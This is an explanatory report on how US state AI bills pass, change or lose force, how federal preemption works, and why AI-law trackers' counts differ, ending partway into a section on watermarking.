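# Tracking AI legislation outcomes and federal preemption of state AI laws

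## What can happen to a state AI bill, and what is federal preemption?

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both make laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and so far the states have made most of them. State AI laws cover subjects including faked sexual images, companion chatbots, hiring software and the safety plans of companies that train the largest models. Since 2025, some members of Congress and President Donald Trump's administration have tried to stop or override these laws, arguing that a patchwork of state rules holds back a national industry. Tracking legislation outcomes means recording whether each bill passed, how its text changed along the way, and whether the resulting law took effect and stayed in force. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is one of several ways a law can lose its force after it passes.

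### From introduction to the governor's desk

After a legislator introduces a state bill, the chamber's leaders assign it to a committee, whose members may hold a hearing and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. If the chamber passes the bill, it goes through the same steps in the second chamber (Nebraska has only one chamber) and, if it passes there too, goes to the governor. Legislators can rewrite the text at nearly any step, so the final version sometimes keeps the original bill number but little of the original text.

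Most bills never reach the governor. On average, fewer than 15 percent of state bills become law, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page run by the government-relations firm MultiState. The typical bill stalls and lapses when the session ends, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*; legislators seldom vote bills down. Many legislatures also set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must have passed its first chamber. When New York's legislature adjourned in June 2025, more than half a dozen AI bills lapsed. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*, by the advocacy group TCAI, lists them as bills "killed by the clock", including proposals on chatbots and on protections for minors.

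A bill that stalls in one year can carry over to the next in some states but not in others. Ballotpedia's *State legislative sessions* lists four legislatures (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a sponsor whose bill failed in Texas in 2025 has to wait for the 2027 regular session. Most other legislatures work in two-year sessions. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of such a session in 2026, MultiState counts 23 that carry unfinished bills over from the first year. In the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce their bills. These rules affect bill counts, because a proposal pursued over two years can appear as one bill in some states and two in others.

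Legislators also have ways around their own deadlines. In Iowa, they can send a bill that missed a deadline to a tax or spending committee, which is exempt from the deadlines. A governor or legislature can also call a special session for a stated purpose. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, called one in August 2025, where legislators reconsidered the state's AI Act.

The governor can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. In most states, a bill the governor leaves unsigned becomes law. MultiState reports that in eleven states, the bill dies if the governor does not act on it after the legislature has adjourned, which is called a pocket veto. Legislators can override an ordinary veto if they have the votes and are still in session. Idaho allows no override of a veto issued after adjournment, and several other states make legislators wait for a special session or the next regular one. Vetoes have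 ended some of the most ambitious AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from the largest models, in 2024, and Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on the use of AI in important decisions about individuals in 2025.

### After the signature

A signed bill can still change before anyone has to obey it. In New York, this routinely happens through chapter amendments. After both chambers have passed a bill, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors, then signs the bill as passed and issues a memo listing the agreed changes. The legislature enacts them as a separate bill in its next session. The agreement has no legal force. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, describes it as a handshake, but one that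 has held even when party control changed. In 2019, a newly Democratic Senate passed six amendments to bills from the previous year.

Governor Kathy Hochul uses the device heavily. In *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, Bragg and Mellins (2024) found that she had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and vetoed about one in eight. Critics object that a handful of officials privately rewrite bills that 213 legislators debated and passed in public, and sometimes remove the central provision. A 2023 bill would have listed the owners of limited liability companies in a public database, but after the negotiation only law enforcement and regulators could see the names. Its sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, told Bragg and Mellins that he still preferred an amendment to a veto, since legislators can pursue the rest later. Advocates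 in the same article doubted that they would, because it is hard to revive enthusiasm for the missing part after a partial victory.

The best-known AI example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The legislature passed it in June 2025. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing a text almost identical to California's frontier-model law, and that she signed the original bill on December 19 after the sponsors accepted substantial changes. She signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). A list that pairs the December signature with the June text therefore describes a version that Hochul and the sponsors had already agreed to replace.

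Delay is more common than amendment. New state laws usually take effect 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the legislature's final adjournment, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Tracking key legislative protocol issues*, but legislators can set a later date in the bill and postpone it after enactment. Colorado enacted its AI Act in 2024. At a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on how to revise it, so they postponed its start to June 30, 2026. A long wait gives companies time to prepare and opponents time to seek changes before the law has had any effects that either side could cite.

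A law can also end or lapse in practice. The legislature may repeal it, with or without a replacement. A court may issue an injunction, an order forbidding officials to enforce all or part of it, temporarily during a lawsuit or permanently. Or officials may bring no cases. Non-enforcement does not change the law's text, and it matters most where only the state can sue, because no one else can enforce the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that neither New York's nor California's frontier-model law gives private individuals a right to sue.

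### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied forms. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. It is implied when courts infer the displacement from a federal law's structure and purpose, on the grounds of either field or conflict preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot comply with both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

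Preemption depends on what Congress intended, so small differences in wording can determine whether a state law is displaced. The Supreme Court has read clauses that displace state laws "related to" a subject very broadly, but it reads "covering" more narrowly. Under a railroad statute that used "covering", the Court held that federal speed limits displaced claims that a train had gone too fast. It allowed claims about missing warning devices at the same crossing because the federal rules did not deal fully enough with those devices. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but they do so inconsistently. Since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, lower courts have disagreed about whether the presumption still applies to express preemption clauses.

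A preemption clause can work as a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since employers must pay at least the federal rate. *Fair Labor Standards Act Preemption* (Dorris, 2009) notes that states can enact stricter rules. The Federal Meat Inspection Act sets a ceiling by forbidding state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court used that clause to set aside California rules for slaughterhouses, even though the companies could have complied with both the state and federal rules. Such a ceiling can still leave states a role. Under two other statutes with similar wording, the Court has let states keep requirements that match the federal ones and award damages to people injured by a breach.

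Congress can limit either kind of clause with a savings clause, which lists state laws that the preemption does not override. These lists give less protection than they appear to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured plaintiff relied on a savings clause in the federal auto-safety statute. The Court agreed that the statute did not expressly preempt the claim, but held that federal law impliedly preempted it as an obstacle to federal policy.

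A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period. Congress may combine it with federal rules or provide none. *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019), a guide from the public-health law organization ChangeLab Solutions, calls the second approach vacuum preemption. An example is the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Such a ban would have been unusual. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviewed a century of federal decisions on new technologies and found that Congress typically supplies a federal rule when it displaces state ones, and rarely displaces state law across a whole policy area.

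The Constitution also limits preemption. Federal law can preempt state law only if it is made within the powers that the Constitution grants, and those powers do not include giving orders to state legislatures. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when it struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court held that Congress could regulate the betting itself but could not tell states what to enact. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the decision to mean that Congress cannot bar states from regulating a field unless a federal scheme governs private conduct in it. It is less clear how extensive that scheme must be. The 1978 statute that cut back federal regulation of airlines also barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, and courts have enforced that bar for decades.

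A president has even less power to preempt state law. Federal agencies can preempt it through regulations, but only when Congress has authorized them to, and an executive order only directs the executive branch. The December 2025 order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws therefore did not preempt any of them. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains that under this approach, a state law is blocked only after the Justice Department sues and a judge grants an injunction.

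The debate over preemption is much older than AI. Supporters of preemption want specialists in a federal agency to write one rule for companies that sell nationwide. Opponents argue that states can try out different policies, that citizens have more say in a state capital than in Washington, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules don't cover.

### Oversight, and why anyone watches it

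Many AI laws give outsiders no view into a company. A law that funds AI research or sets up a study committee, for example, places no obligation on a developer (the company that builds a system) or a deployer (the organization that uses it on or for other people). An oversight duty is a legal duty that lets outsiders see, check or stop what an AI system or its maker does, or that requires a human to review an automated decision. Some oversight duties in a bill can survive while others are removed, as happened with the RAISE Act. The act kept a duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before they passed the bill. The chapter amendment removed a ban on releasing a model that its developer judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and left a duty to report on that risk.

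Some researchers care about such changes because of their possible cumulative effect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over their societies without any AI system malfunctioning or rebelling. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over the work, governments will need citizens less, while companies that profit from AI will gain money to influence policy and a motive to resist regulation. Human control could then shrink through lawful steps, including what they call "explicit policy decisions which remove humans from certain critical processes". A veto, a repeal or a preemption clause could be such a step. Kulveit and colleagues list legal mandates for human oversight among the possible remedies, but expect them to serve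 mostly as stopgaps, since the more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

The case made by Kulveit and colleagues is theoretical. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe only the feedback that makes matters worse, and picture a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and push back, so a trend may stall or reverse. Legislative records are one place to look for both patterns, since they contain the lobbying and the backlash, but they are an indirect measure. The political indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose include the complexity of legislation and AI's role in forming policy, and a count of AI statutes measures neither.

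Others argue that losing a rule does not always reduce oversight. A rule may be badly drafted, or may cost a great deal without giving outsiders useful information, and removing such a rule removes only the cost. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite as a precedent a law Vermont enacted in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Barack Obama signed a statute that replaced such state laws with a far weaker federal standard. Experts broadly agreed that these foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Colorado's AI Act has drawn similar complaints, some from the governor who signed it.

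This objection is strong if the deleted duty gave outsiders nothing they could use, but weaker if the duty worked and companies merely disliked the expense. Counting repeals does not distinguish these cases, so one has to compare what companies had to do before with what they have to do afterwards. The same comparison applies to preemption, which can leave an industry under heavier supervision than before. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the federal regulators of nuclear power and medicines, both of which critics accuse of slowing innovation well beyond what safety requires.

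## How do trackers count AI laws, and why do their totals differ?

Legislature associations, universities, advocacy groups, trade bodies and law firms keep trackers, which are regularly updated lists of AI bills that give each bill's subject and status. Their totals can differ widely. For 2025, a government-relations firm counted 144 new state AI laws and a privacy think tank counted 20. Both figures are defensible because the two organizations chose bills for different readers.

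### Who keeps the lists

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which works for state legislators and their staff, keeps a broad list of AI bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that the list had 1,033 bills for 2025, on subjects from health care and elections to energy and the courts.

MultiState sells bill tracking to hundreds of clients who pay it not to miss anything, so it makes sense that its public list is broad. The list combines everything those clients want to follow, including bills on driverless cars, facial recognition and study committees, as well as budget items that fund education about AI.

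New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes a yearly review of enacted state technology laws, with AI as one of eight categories. The center's 2024 report, *The State of State Technology Policy*, lists every tracked bill in an appendix, so anyone can check the total. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, searches bill texts for keywords. It separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" bills, which deal with AI inside another field, such as a health-care bill that regulates diagnostic software.

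Other organizations choose legislation that matters to people who handle companies' legal compliance. Gluck and her co-authors at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit concerned with data and technology policy, looked for bills likely to create compliance work for businesses. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses stricter criteria. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) leaves out laws that bind only government, set up task forces, or apply to only one sector, such as hiring. In March 2026 it listed eight signed laws from all years combined. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected topics in five states: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. Law firms publish such guides partly to attract clients who need advice on the rules.

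The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), an advocacy group, campaigns for the kind of law it counts. It reports that its experts advised sponsors or testified in more than 25 states in the first half of 2026 (Transparency Coalition, 2026), and a sister organization lobbies for bills. Its total therefore includes some laws it helped to pass.

An advocacy group can present a high total as momentum for regulation, while a business group can present it as evidence of a patchwork of state laws that federal law should replace. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, counted 113 state AI laws in 2024, according to the technology news site Built In, while MultiState counted 99. The difference doesn't show that either group miscounted, but a total means little unless readers know which bills it includes.

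### The choices that move a total

The most important choice in counting AI laws is what makes a bill an AI bill. Some reports count any bill that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". That rule misses bills on facial recognition that never use the phrase, and includes bills that mention AI only in passing. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful method, developed at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The researchers first searched for a set of terms including "deep fake" and "large language model". They then kept a bill if it contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase for automated decisions, or if it used enough of the other terms for its length. An Arizona bill on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once did not qualify.

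This left Pham and colleagues with 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. About 30 percent of these focused on setting up task forces, so even a careful test of relevance still leaves many bills that place no duty on a company. The researchers also dropped about 89 budget bills because such bills cover many unrelated subjects. A list built this way could miss New York's 2025 rules on AI companions (chatbots designed to keep up a relationship with the user), which the state passed inside a budget bill.

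The Denver researchers tested their keywords on about 650 hand-classified bills. They deleted 36 search patterns, including "bias", "token" and "temperature", which appear in many bills unrelated to AI. Their core and adjacent tiers show how much the definition alone can change a total. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *State Spotlight* (2026) reports 108 AI-related bills in Colorado, 38 of them core.

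Legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers at once, and at most one of these companion bills usually reaches the governor. A tracker that counts both adds a bill to its total without adding a law, which lowers the enactment rate (laws enacted divided by bills introduced). The IAPP and Steptoe list companion bills on one line. MultiState does not explain in its method note how it treats them.

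Listing companion bills together can also make it look as if one bill has passed both chambers when it hasn't. In August 2026, Steptoe's entry for a pair of California bills on chatbots and children recorded passage by the Assembly and by the Senate. Each chamber had passed only its own bill, so both bills still needed approval from the other chamber.

Resolutions raise a similar question, because some have practical effects. Delaware used a joint resolution to create a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies can test AI products under official supervision. Gluck and colleagues describe the sandbox as enacted but do not include it in their list of 20 enacted measures.

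The word "enacted" is ambiguous. Gluck and colleagues apply it to any bill that has passed both chambers, even if the governor has yet to act. When they published in October 2025, governors had signed 11 of their 20 bills, and the other nine were awaiting a governor's decision in California or New York. Governor Newsom later vetoed at least two of the nine, according to Steptoe's tracker. One would have restricted the companion chatbots that children can use, and the other would have required warnings on software that imitates real people.

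Totals also depend on when a tracker counts a bill as enacted and which years it covers. Gluck and colleagues counted New York's RAISE Act as enacted about two months before Governor Hochul signed it. Steptoe's 2026 tracker still lists the act, because New York's session runs for two years, and lists the March 2026 chapter amendment separately under enacted laws. The same set of rules can therefore appear as one 2025 law in one count and as two laws in a 2026 list. Bills that carry over between years cause the same problem on a larger scale, and adding two annual totals can count them twice.

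### Working through the 2025 totals

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, though another page on the firm's website gives 145 laws. The NYU center's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counts 159 AI laws. The Transparency Coalition (2025) had counted 73 by late October, out of nearly 600 bills. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* lists 657 core bills for the year.

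| Source | AI bills, 2025 | AI laws, 2025 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | End of year |
| NCSL list, as reported by Gluck and colleagues | 1,033 | No figure given | October or earlier |
| Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data | 657 (core only) | No figure given | End of year |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | 73 | Late October |
| Gluck and colleagues (FPF) | 210 | 20, including nine unsigned | September |
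| Brennen and colleagues (NYU) | No figure given | 159 | End of year |

The widest gap, between MultiState's 144 laws and FPF's 20, is also the easiest to explain. MultiState groups its laws by whom they bind. Twenty-seven contain no mandate, such as those that set up study groups. Another 22 apply only to government, and 67 deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), mostly by punishing people who make or share them. The other 28 impose specific duties on private developers or deployers. For FPF's count, Gluck and colleagues looked for roughly this last group, and excluded changes to criminal law and bills on elections, housing, farming and public education.

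The two lists still do not match exactly. MultiState counted to the end of December, while Gluck and colleagues stopped earlier and included unsigned bills. Their selection was also narrower than if they had included every bill that places an obligation on industry. When they sorted NCSL's 1,033 bills by whether each placed an obligation on industry, 295 did and 685 did not, which leaves 53 unaccounted for. Only 160 of FPF's own 210 bills (76.2 percent) placed obligations on industry. Much of the gap between 295 and 160 probably comes from the subjects that FPF excludes, since a housing or education bill can also bind a company.

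FPF's enactment rate of about 9 percent warrants caution for the same reason. The 20 laws exclude those that deal only with government use of AI, but the 210 bills include many bills of that kind. Dividing the 20 laws by the 160 bills that bind industry gives 12.5 percent, and removing the two vetoed bills from the 20 lowers the rate to about 11 percent. The rate can therefore differ by a few points depending on which bills each list includes, even when the legislative outcomes are the same.

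The Transparency Coalition counted 73 laws, about half of MultiState's total. Its earlier cut-off explains little of the gap, because MultiState added only a handful of laws after its own November report. The coalition also tracked about half as many bills, which suggests a narrower definition of AI legislation, close in size to the Denver center's core category. Its release does not give that definition. About 12 percent of the bills in each count became law, so the two organizations roughly agree on how likely an AI bill was to pass.

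NYU's total is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It exceeds MultiState's by 15, although MultiState describes its definition as broad and both counts cover the whole year. NYU's total also excludes data-center laws, which it counts separately. Adding the 37 from 2025 would raise the total to 196. The two organizations' summaries do not explain the difference, and finding the cause would require comparing their lists bill by bill.

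### The first half of 2026

In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026. The Transparency Coalition counted 84 up to June 30. The dates are almost the same, so they cannot explain the gap of 25 laws.

The coalition counted laws "passed or enacted", which suggests that it included bills still awaiting a signature. Other things being equal, that should have made its total the higher one, so the gap is probably larger than it looks. Laws on data centers do not explain the gap either, because Brennen counts 28 of them separately from the 109. The remaining explanation is that the two organizations define an AI law differently. But the coalition's definition is not simply narrower, because its examples include limits on phones and other devices during the school day, which many people would not consider AI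 regulation.

These differences can even change whether lawmaking appears to be speeding up or slowing down. NYU counted about 10 percent fewer laws by July 1, 2026, than the 121 it had counted by the same date in 2025. The Transparency Coalition's total rose from 73 laws in ten months of 2025 to 84 in six months of 2026, but the 2025 figure covered bills that governors had signed, while the 2026 figure also included bills that had passed but not been signed. NYU's comparison is safer because it uses the same center's count at the same point in each year. Mixing the two sources would be worse, since comparing NYU's 121 laws for 2025 with the coalition's 84 for 2026 would suggest a fall of almost a third.

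### What a status column misses

Readers would learn little about what companies have to do from even a perfect count of AI laws. The IAPP divides a bill's progress into six stages, from introduction to the governor's signature, and most trackers use a similar sequence. These stages don't show what legislators removed from a bill before passing it or what happens after it is signed.

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act counts as one law for 2025, but MultiState notes that legislators removed many of the original bill's duties for private companies and applied them only to government. Connecticut's Senate passed a broad bill on high-risk AI only after its sponsors had cut it back mainly to disclosure rules, and the bill then failed to become law. A tracker that records passage by one chamber would show progress for that bill even though it had lost much of its content.

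A new law can also add to a tracker's total while reducing an existing duty. In 2024 Utah required companies to disclose their use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. A 2025 law, SB 226, limited this requirement to high-risk conversations that a person might rely on for a significant decision, such as one about money or medical care. The IAPP lists the original and the amendment as two of its eight signed laws, and Gluck and colleagues include the amendment among their 20.

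A bill's title can mislead trackers. SB 25B-004, which postponed Colorado's AI Act, was titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems". The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data describes it in one passage of its report as a new transparency law that required disclosure and impact assessments for automated systems, and in another, correctly, as a delay of the existing act. The state's final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), mentions only the delay, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. So does the abstract on Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025), a page from the company that supplies the center's data. FPF's method avoids this error because it excludes laws that only extend the start date of an earlier one.

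Annual totals never go down when a law loses its force. If a court blocks a 2025 law in 2026, the 2025 total stays the same, and if legislators repeal the law through a new bill in 2026, the 2026 total may rise by one. The totals also don't show whether officials have ever brought a case under a law. Finding out whether a duty still applies requires checking the current statute, the court record and the enforcing agency's actions separately.

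### A five-question sheet

The sheet below is original to this report, and no tracker publishes scores based on it. For each duty in a law, it records the facts that a count leaves out.

1. **Who is bound?** The answer may be a developer, a deployer, a government agency, a private person who misuses a tool, or nobody. MultiState's breakdown of its 144 laws is useful because it answers this question.
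2. **What must they do?** Maine's 2025 chatbot law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to software. An Illinois law from the same year bars therapists from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions. Both count as one AI law, but the Illinois rule restricts what professionals may do with the technology, while Maine's only requires a notice.
3. **Which outsider checks?** This could be a regulator, an independent auditor, a court or the person affected. The California chatbot bills would require an outside audit and send the auditor's report to the attorney general. The Illinois therapy law requires consent for some uses of AI but no formal record-keeping, according to Gluck and colleagues, which may make a breach harder to detect.
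4. **What follows a breach?** Penalties matter, and so do the ways to avoid them. Utah's law on mental-health chatbots gives a company an affirmative defense, a legal argument that can defeat a claim, if the company has written a detailed safeguard policy and kept the required documents.
5. **Is the duty in force?** The answer needs a date beside it, because an amendment, a delay or a court order can change it.

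The questions are best answered from the current statute, since summaries often describe an earlier version. Each duty needs its own answers, because a single act can combine a strong reporting rule with a weak testing rule. Adding the answers into one score would hide the most useful information, since an oversight duty provides no oversight until it is in force, however large the penalty.

The IAPP's coding is the closest published equivalent. For each bill, the IAPP records which of twelve types of duty the text includes, such as risk assessments, incident reports, outside review or a right to appeal, and whether each falls on developers, deployers or distributors. In the March 2026 edition, Colorado's AI Act has eight types, California's frontier-model law has three and the Texas act has two, differences that a list of signed bills would not show.

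The tracker's entries still do not measure how demanding each duty is. A short notice and a detailed public report can each fill one cell. Colorado's eight entries also described duties that would not begin for almost four months, and legislators later cut the act back. For New York's RAISE Act, the IAPP coded the original text and added a note that the legislature was due to amend it. IAPP's *US State AI Legislation* also acknowledges that when a bill sets different rules for different technologies, the tracker does not show which rule applies to which. The Texas act is one such bill.

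None of the method notes from MultiState, FPF, the IAPP and the Denver center includes a test of whether two people would code the same law the same way. The Denver researchers used a hand-classified sample to improve their keywords, but their published method gives no error rate. They also compared their tracker with NCSL's list and reported that it captures "all bills that appear in both sources", which would be true of any two lists. It would be more informative to report how many of NCSL's bills the keyword search missed.

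The nearest published reliability test covers state guidance on AI in schools, which is mostly advice. For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), two researchers independently coded 36 documents, using 28 yes-or-no questions. They gave the same answer 86.3 percent of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

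A kappa of 0 means that coders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two coders agreed on about six answers in seven, while chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49 percent, so their kappa was 0.73. Researchers usually regard that as substantial agreement, but the coders still had to settle the remaining answers by discussion. They mostly judged whether a document covered a topic. Judging how strict a legal duty is, or whether an outsider can really check it, leaves more room for disagreement, so a stringency score for AI laws would need its own test of coder agreement before anyone relied on small differences between states.

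## How many AI bills become law, and what do they cover?

About one in eight AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 became law, and nearly half of the new laws dealt with deepfakes. MultiState's counts are the easiest to compare across years because they come from one firm's list.

| Year | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | No figure given | Unknown |
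| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |

Another page on MultiState's website gives 635 bills for 2024, which barely changes the rate. NCSL's separate count of bills aimed at the private sector grew similarly, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

### Why the rate fell while laws increased

Legislators introduced 574 more AI bills in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of 91 percent, and enacted 45 more laws, an increase of 45 percent. Because introductions grew faster than enactments, a smaller share of bills became law.

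When a subject becomes popular, legislators often file competing versions of the same idea, and a state rarely needs more than one. Counting rules also lower the share of bills that become law. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the firm lists New York's companion bills separately when it counts introductions but combines them when it counts laws. New York introduces many bills. *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports that New York considered 76 bills on the five most common AI subjects in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them.

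The legislative calendar may also explain part of the fall in the passage rate. In most states, 2024 was the second year of a two-year session, so some bills had already had a year to gather support. Most sessions in 2025 were in their first year, and many unfinished bills could carry over into 2026. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that legislators had become less willing to regulate AI. A rate this low is also not unusual for state bills.

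For 2026, Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) but does not name its source. Dividing Brennen's 109 laws by that total would not give a usable enactment rate, because the two figures come from different organizations' lists and his count stops at July 1.

States enacted another 38 AI laws in the second half of 2025, by Brennen's count. As a rough projection, the same number in the second half of 2026 would bring that year's total to about 147, slightly below the 159 for 2025. California's legislature alone passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

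By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law, down from 39 a year earlier. The calendar could account for up to four states of that decline, because four legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Even so, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, reported in December that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation.

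### What the laws cover

The subjects that attract the most bills do not necessarily produce the most laws. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, counted 223 bills in 2025 on government's own use of AI, more than on any other subject, followed by 113 on consumer protection and 91 on transparency or labeling. But only 22 of the 144 laws on MultiState's list apply solely to government, while 67 concern deepfakes. The Florida report counted 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes combined, fewer than MultiState's deepfake laws alone, so the two organizations must have selected or sorted bills differently. The comparison therefore shows only that deepfake bills passed unusually often.

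Deepfake laws probably pass more easily because most of them require little of the company that makes the software. A few laws require more of companies. For example, MultiState cites a Texas law that gives websites and apps 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

Laws on government use of AI mostly require agencies to disclose how they use it. California's SB 524 requires police to say when AI wrote all or part of a report. A New York law described by AEI requires agencies to disclose their AI tools and to ensure that AI does not displace workers or override collective bargaining agreements.

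Many of the 27 laws without a mandate set up study groups. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) found that 31 states had created an AI committee of this kind by statute or executive order, and 18 had published at least one committee report. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. The reports impose no duties, but earlier research cited in the paper found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws.

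Some laws promote AI or protect its users and makers from regulation. Texas set up a regulatory sandbox in 2025, and Connecticut followed in 2026. "Right to compute" laws protect access to computing power, which can make later restrictions harder to defend. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) lists such measures, under the name "innovation safeguards," among the three most commonly enacted frameworks, alongside laws on health care and chatbots.

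The laws that bind private companies are mostly narrow. By late November 2025, MultiState had identified 26 of the 28 such laws from that year. Fifteen of the 26 apply to companies that deploy AI in a particular industry or for a particular use, including five laws on health care, three on chatbots and two on pricing. California's pricing law bars companies from using pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, and New York's law targets software that helps landlords coordinate rents. None of the broad bills against algorithmic discrimination passed that year.

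Lawmakers in both parties regularly took up AI in health insurance. Insurers use software in utilization review, the process of deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. Nebraska's 2025 law bars insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for denying care on those grounds, while Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials at all. Nebraska's rule is weaker because an insurer might satisfy it by having an employee briefly approve the software's answer. States enacted at least six more laws on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Over the same period, Connecticut and Nebraska both restricted or regulated dynamic pricing, in which software changes prices from moment to moment or customer to customer.

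### How many laws create an oversight duty?

Eight of the 26 laws on MultiState's November list clearly create an oversight duty. This is a rough estimate based on MultiState's summaries, because it does not sort laws by oversight. California's frontier-model law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and send risk summaries to the state. The other seven require a person to review AI output or keep a person in charge of a decision. Six of these concern health care or therapy, in Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska, Nevada and Texas (which has two), and the seventh bars Nevada utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut service in an emergency. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, brings the total to nine.

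| What counts as an oversight duty | Laws | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to outsiders, audits, or human decision or review | 9 | 6% |
| The above, plus notices to users and access to a human agent | 18 | 13% |
| The above, plus every law that binds only government | 40 | 28% |

The middle row adds nine laws, such as Maine's requirement that chatbots identify themselves as machines and a California rule that food-delivery customers must be able to reach a person. A notice that a chatbot is a machine does not show whether it is safe. The last row may overcount the government laws, because some of them may give outsiders nothing to inspect.

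These shares are uncertain because another reader could easily put several laws in different rows, and because short summaries leave out some duties. The summary of Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, for instance, lists only prohibitions, though MultiState says elsewhere on the page that the act kept some transparency rules. The estimate also omits takedown duties for deepfakes and counts a law on one industry the same as a law on frontier models. Still, on any of these readings, fewer than a third of the 2025 laws created an oversight duty.

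### Watermarking

Watermarking is a popular proposal, but few of the many bills on it have become law. A watermark is a pattern embedded in an image, recording or text that identifies it as AI-generated. Some watermarks are visible, while others can only be found with software. Legislators often use the word loosely to include labels and metadata (information stored with a file).

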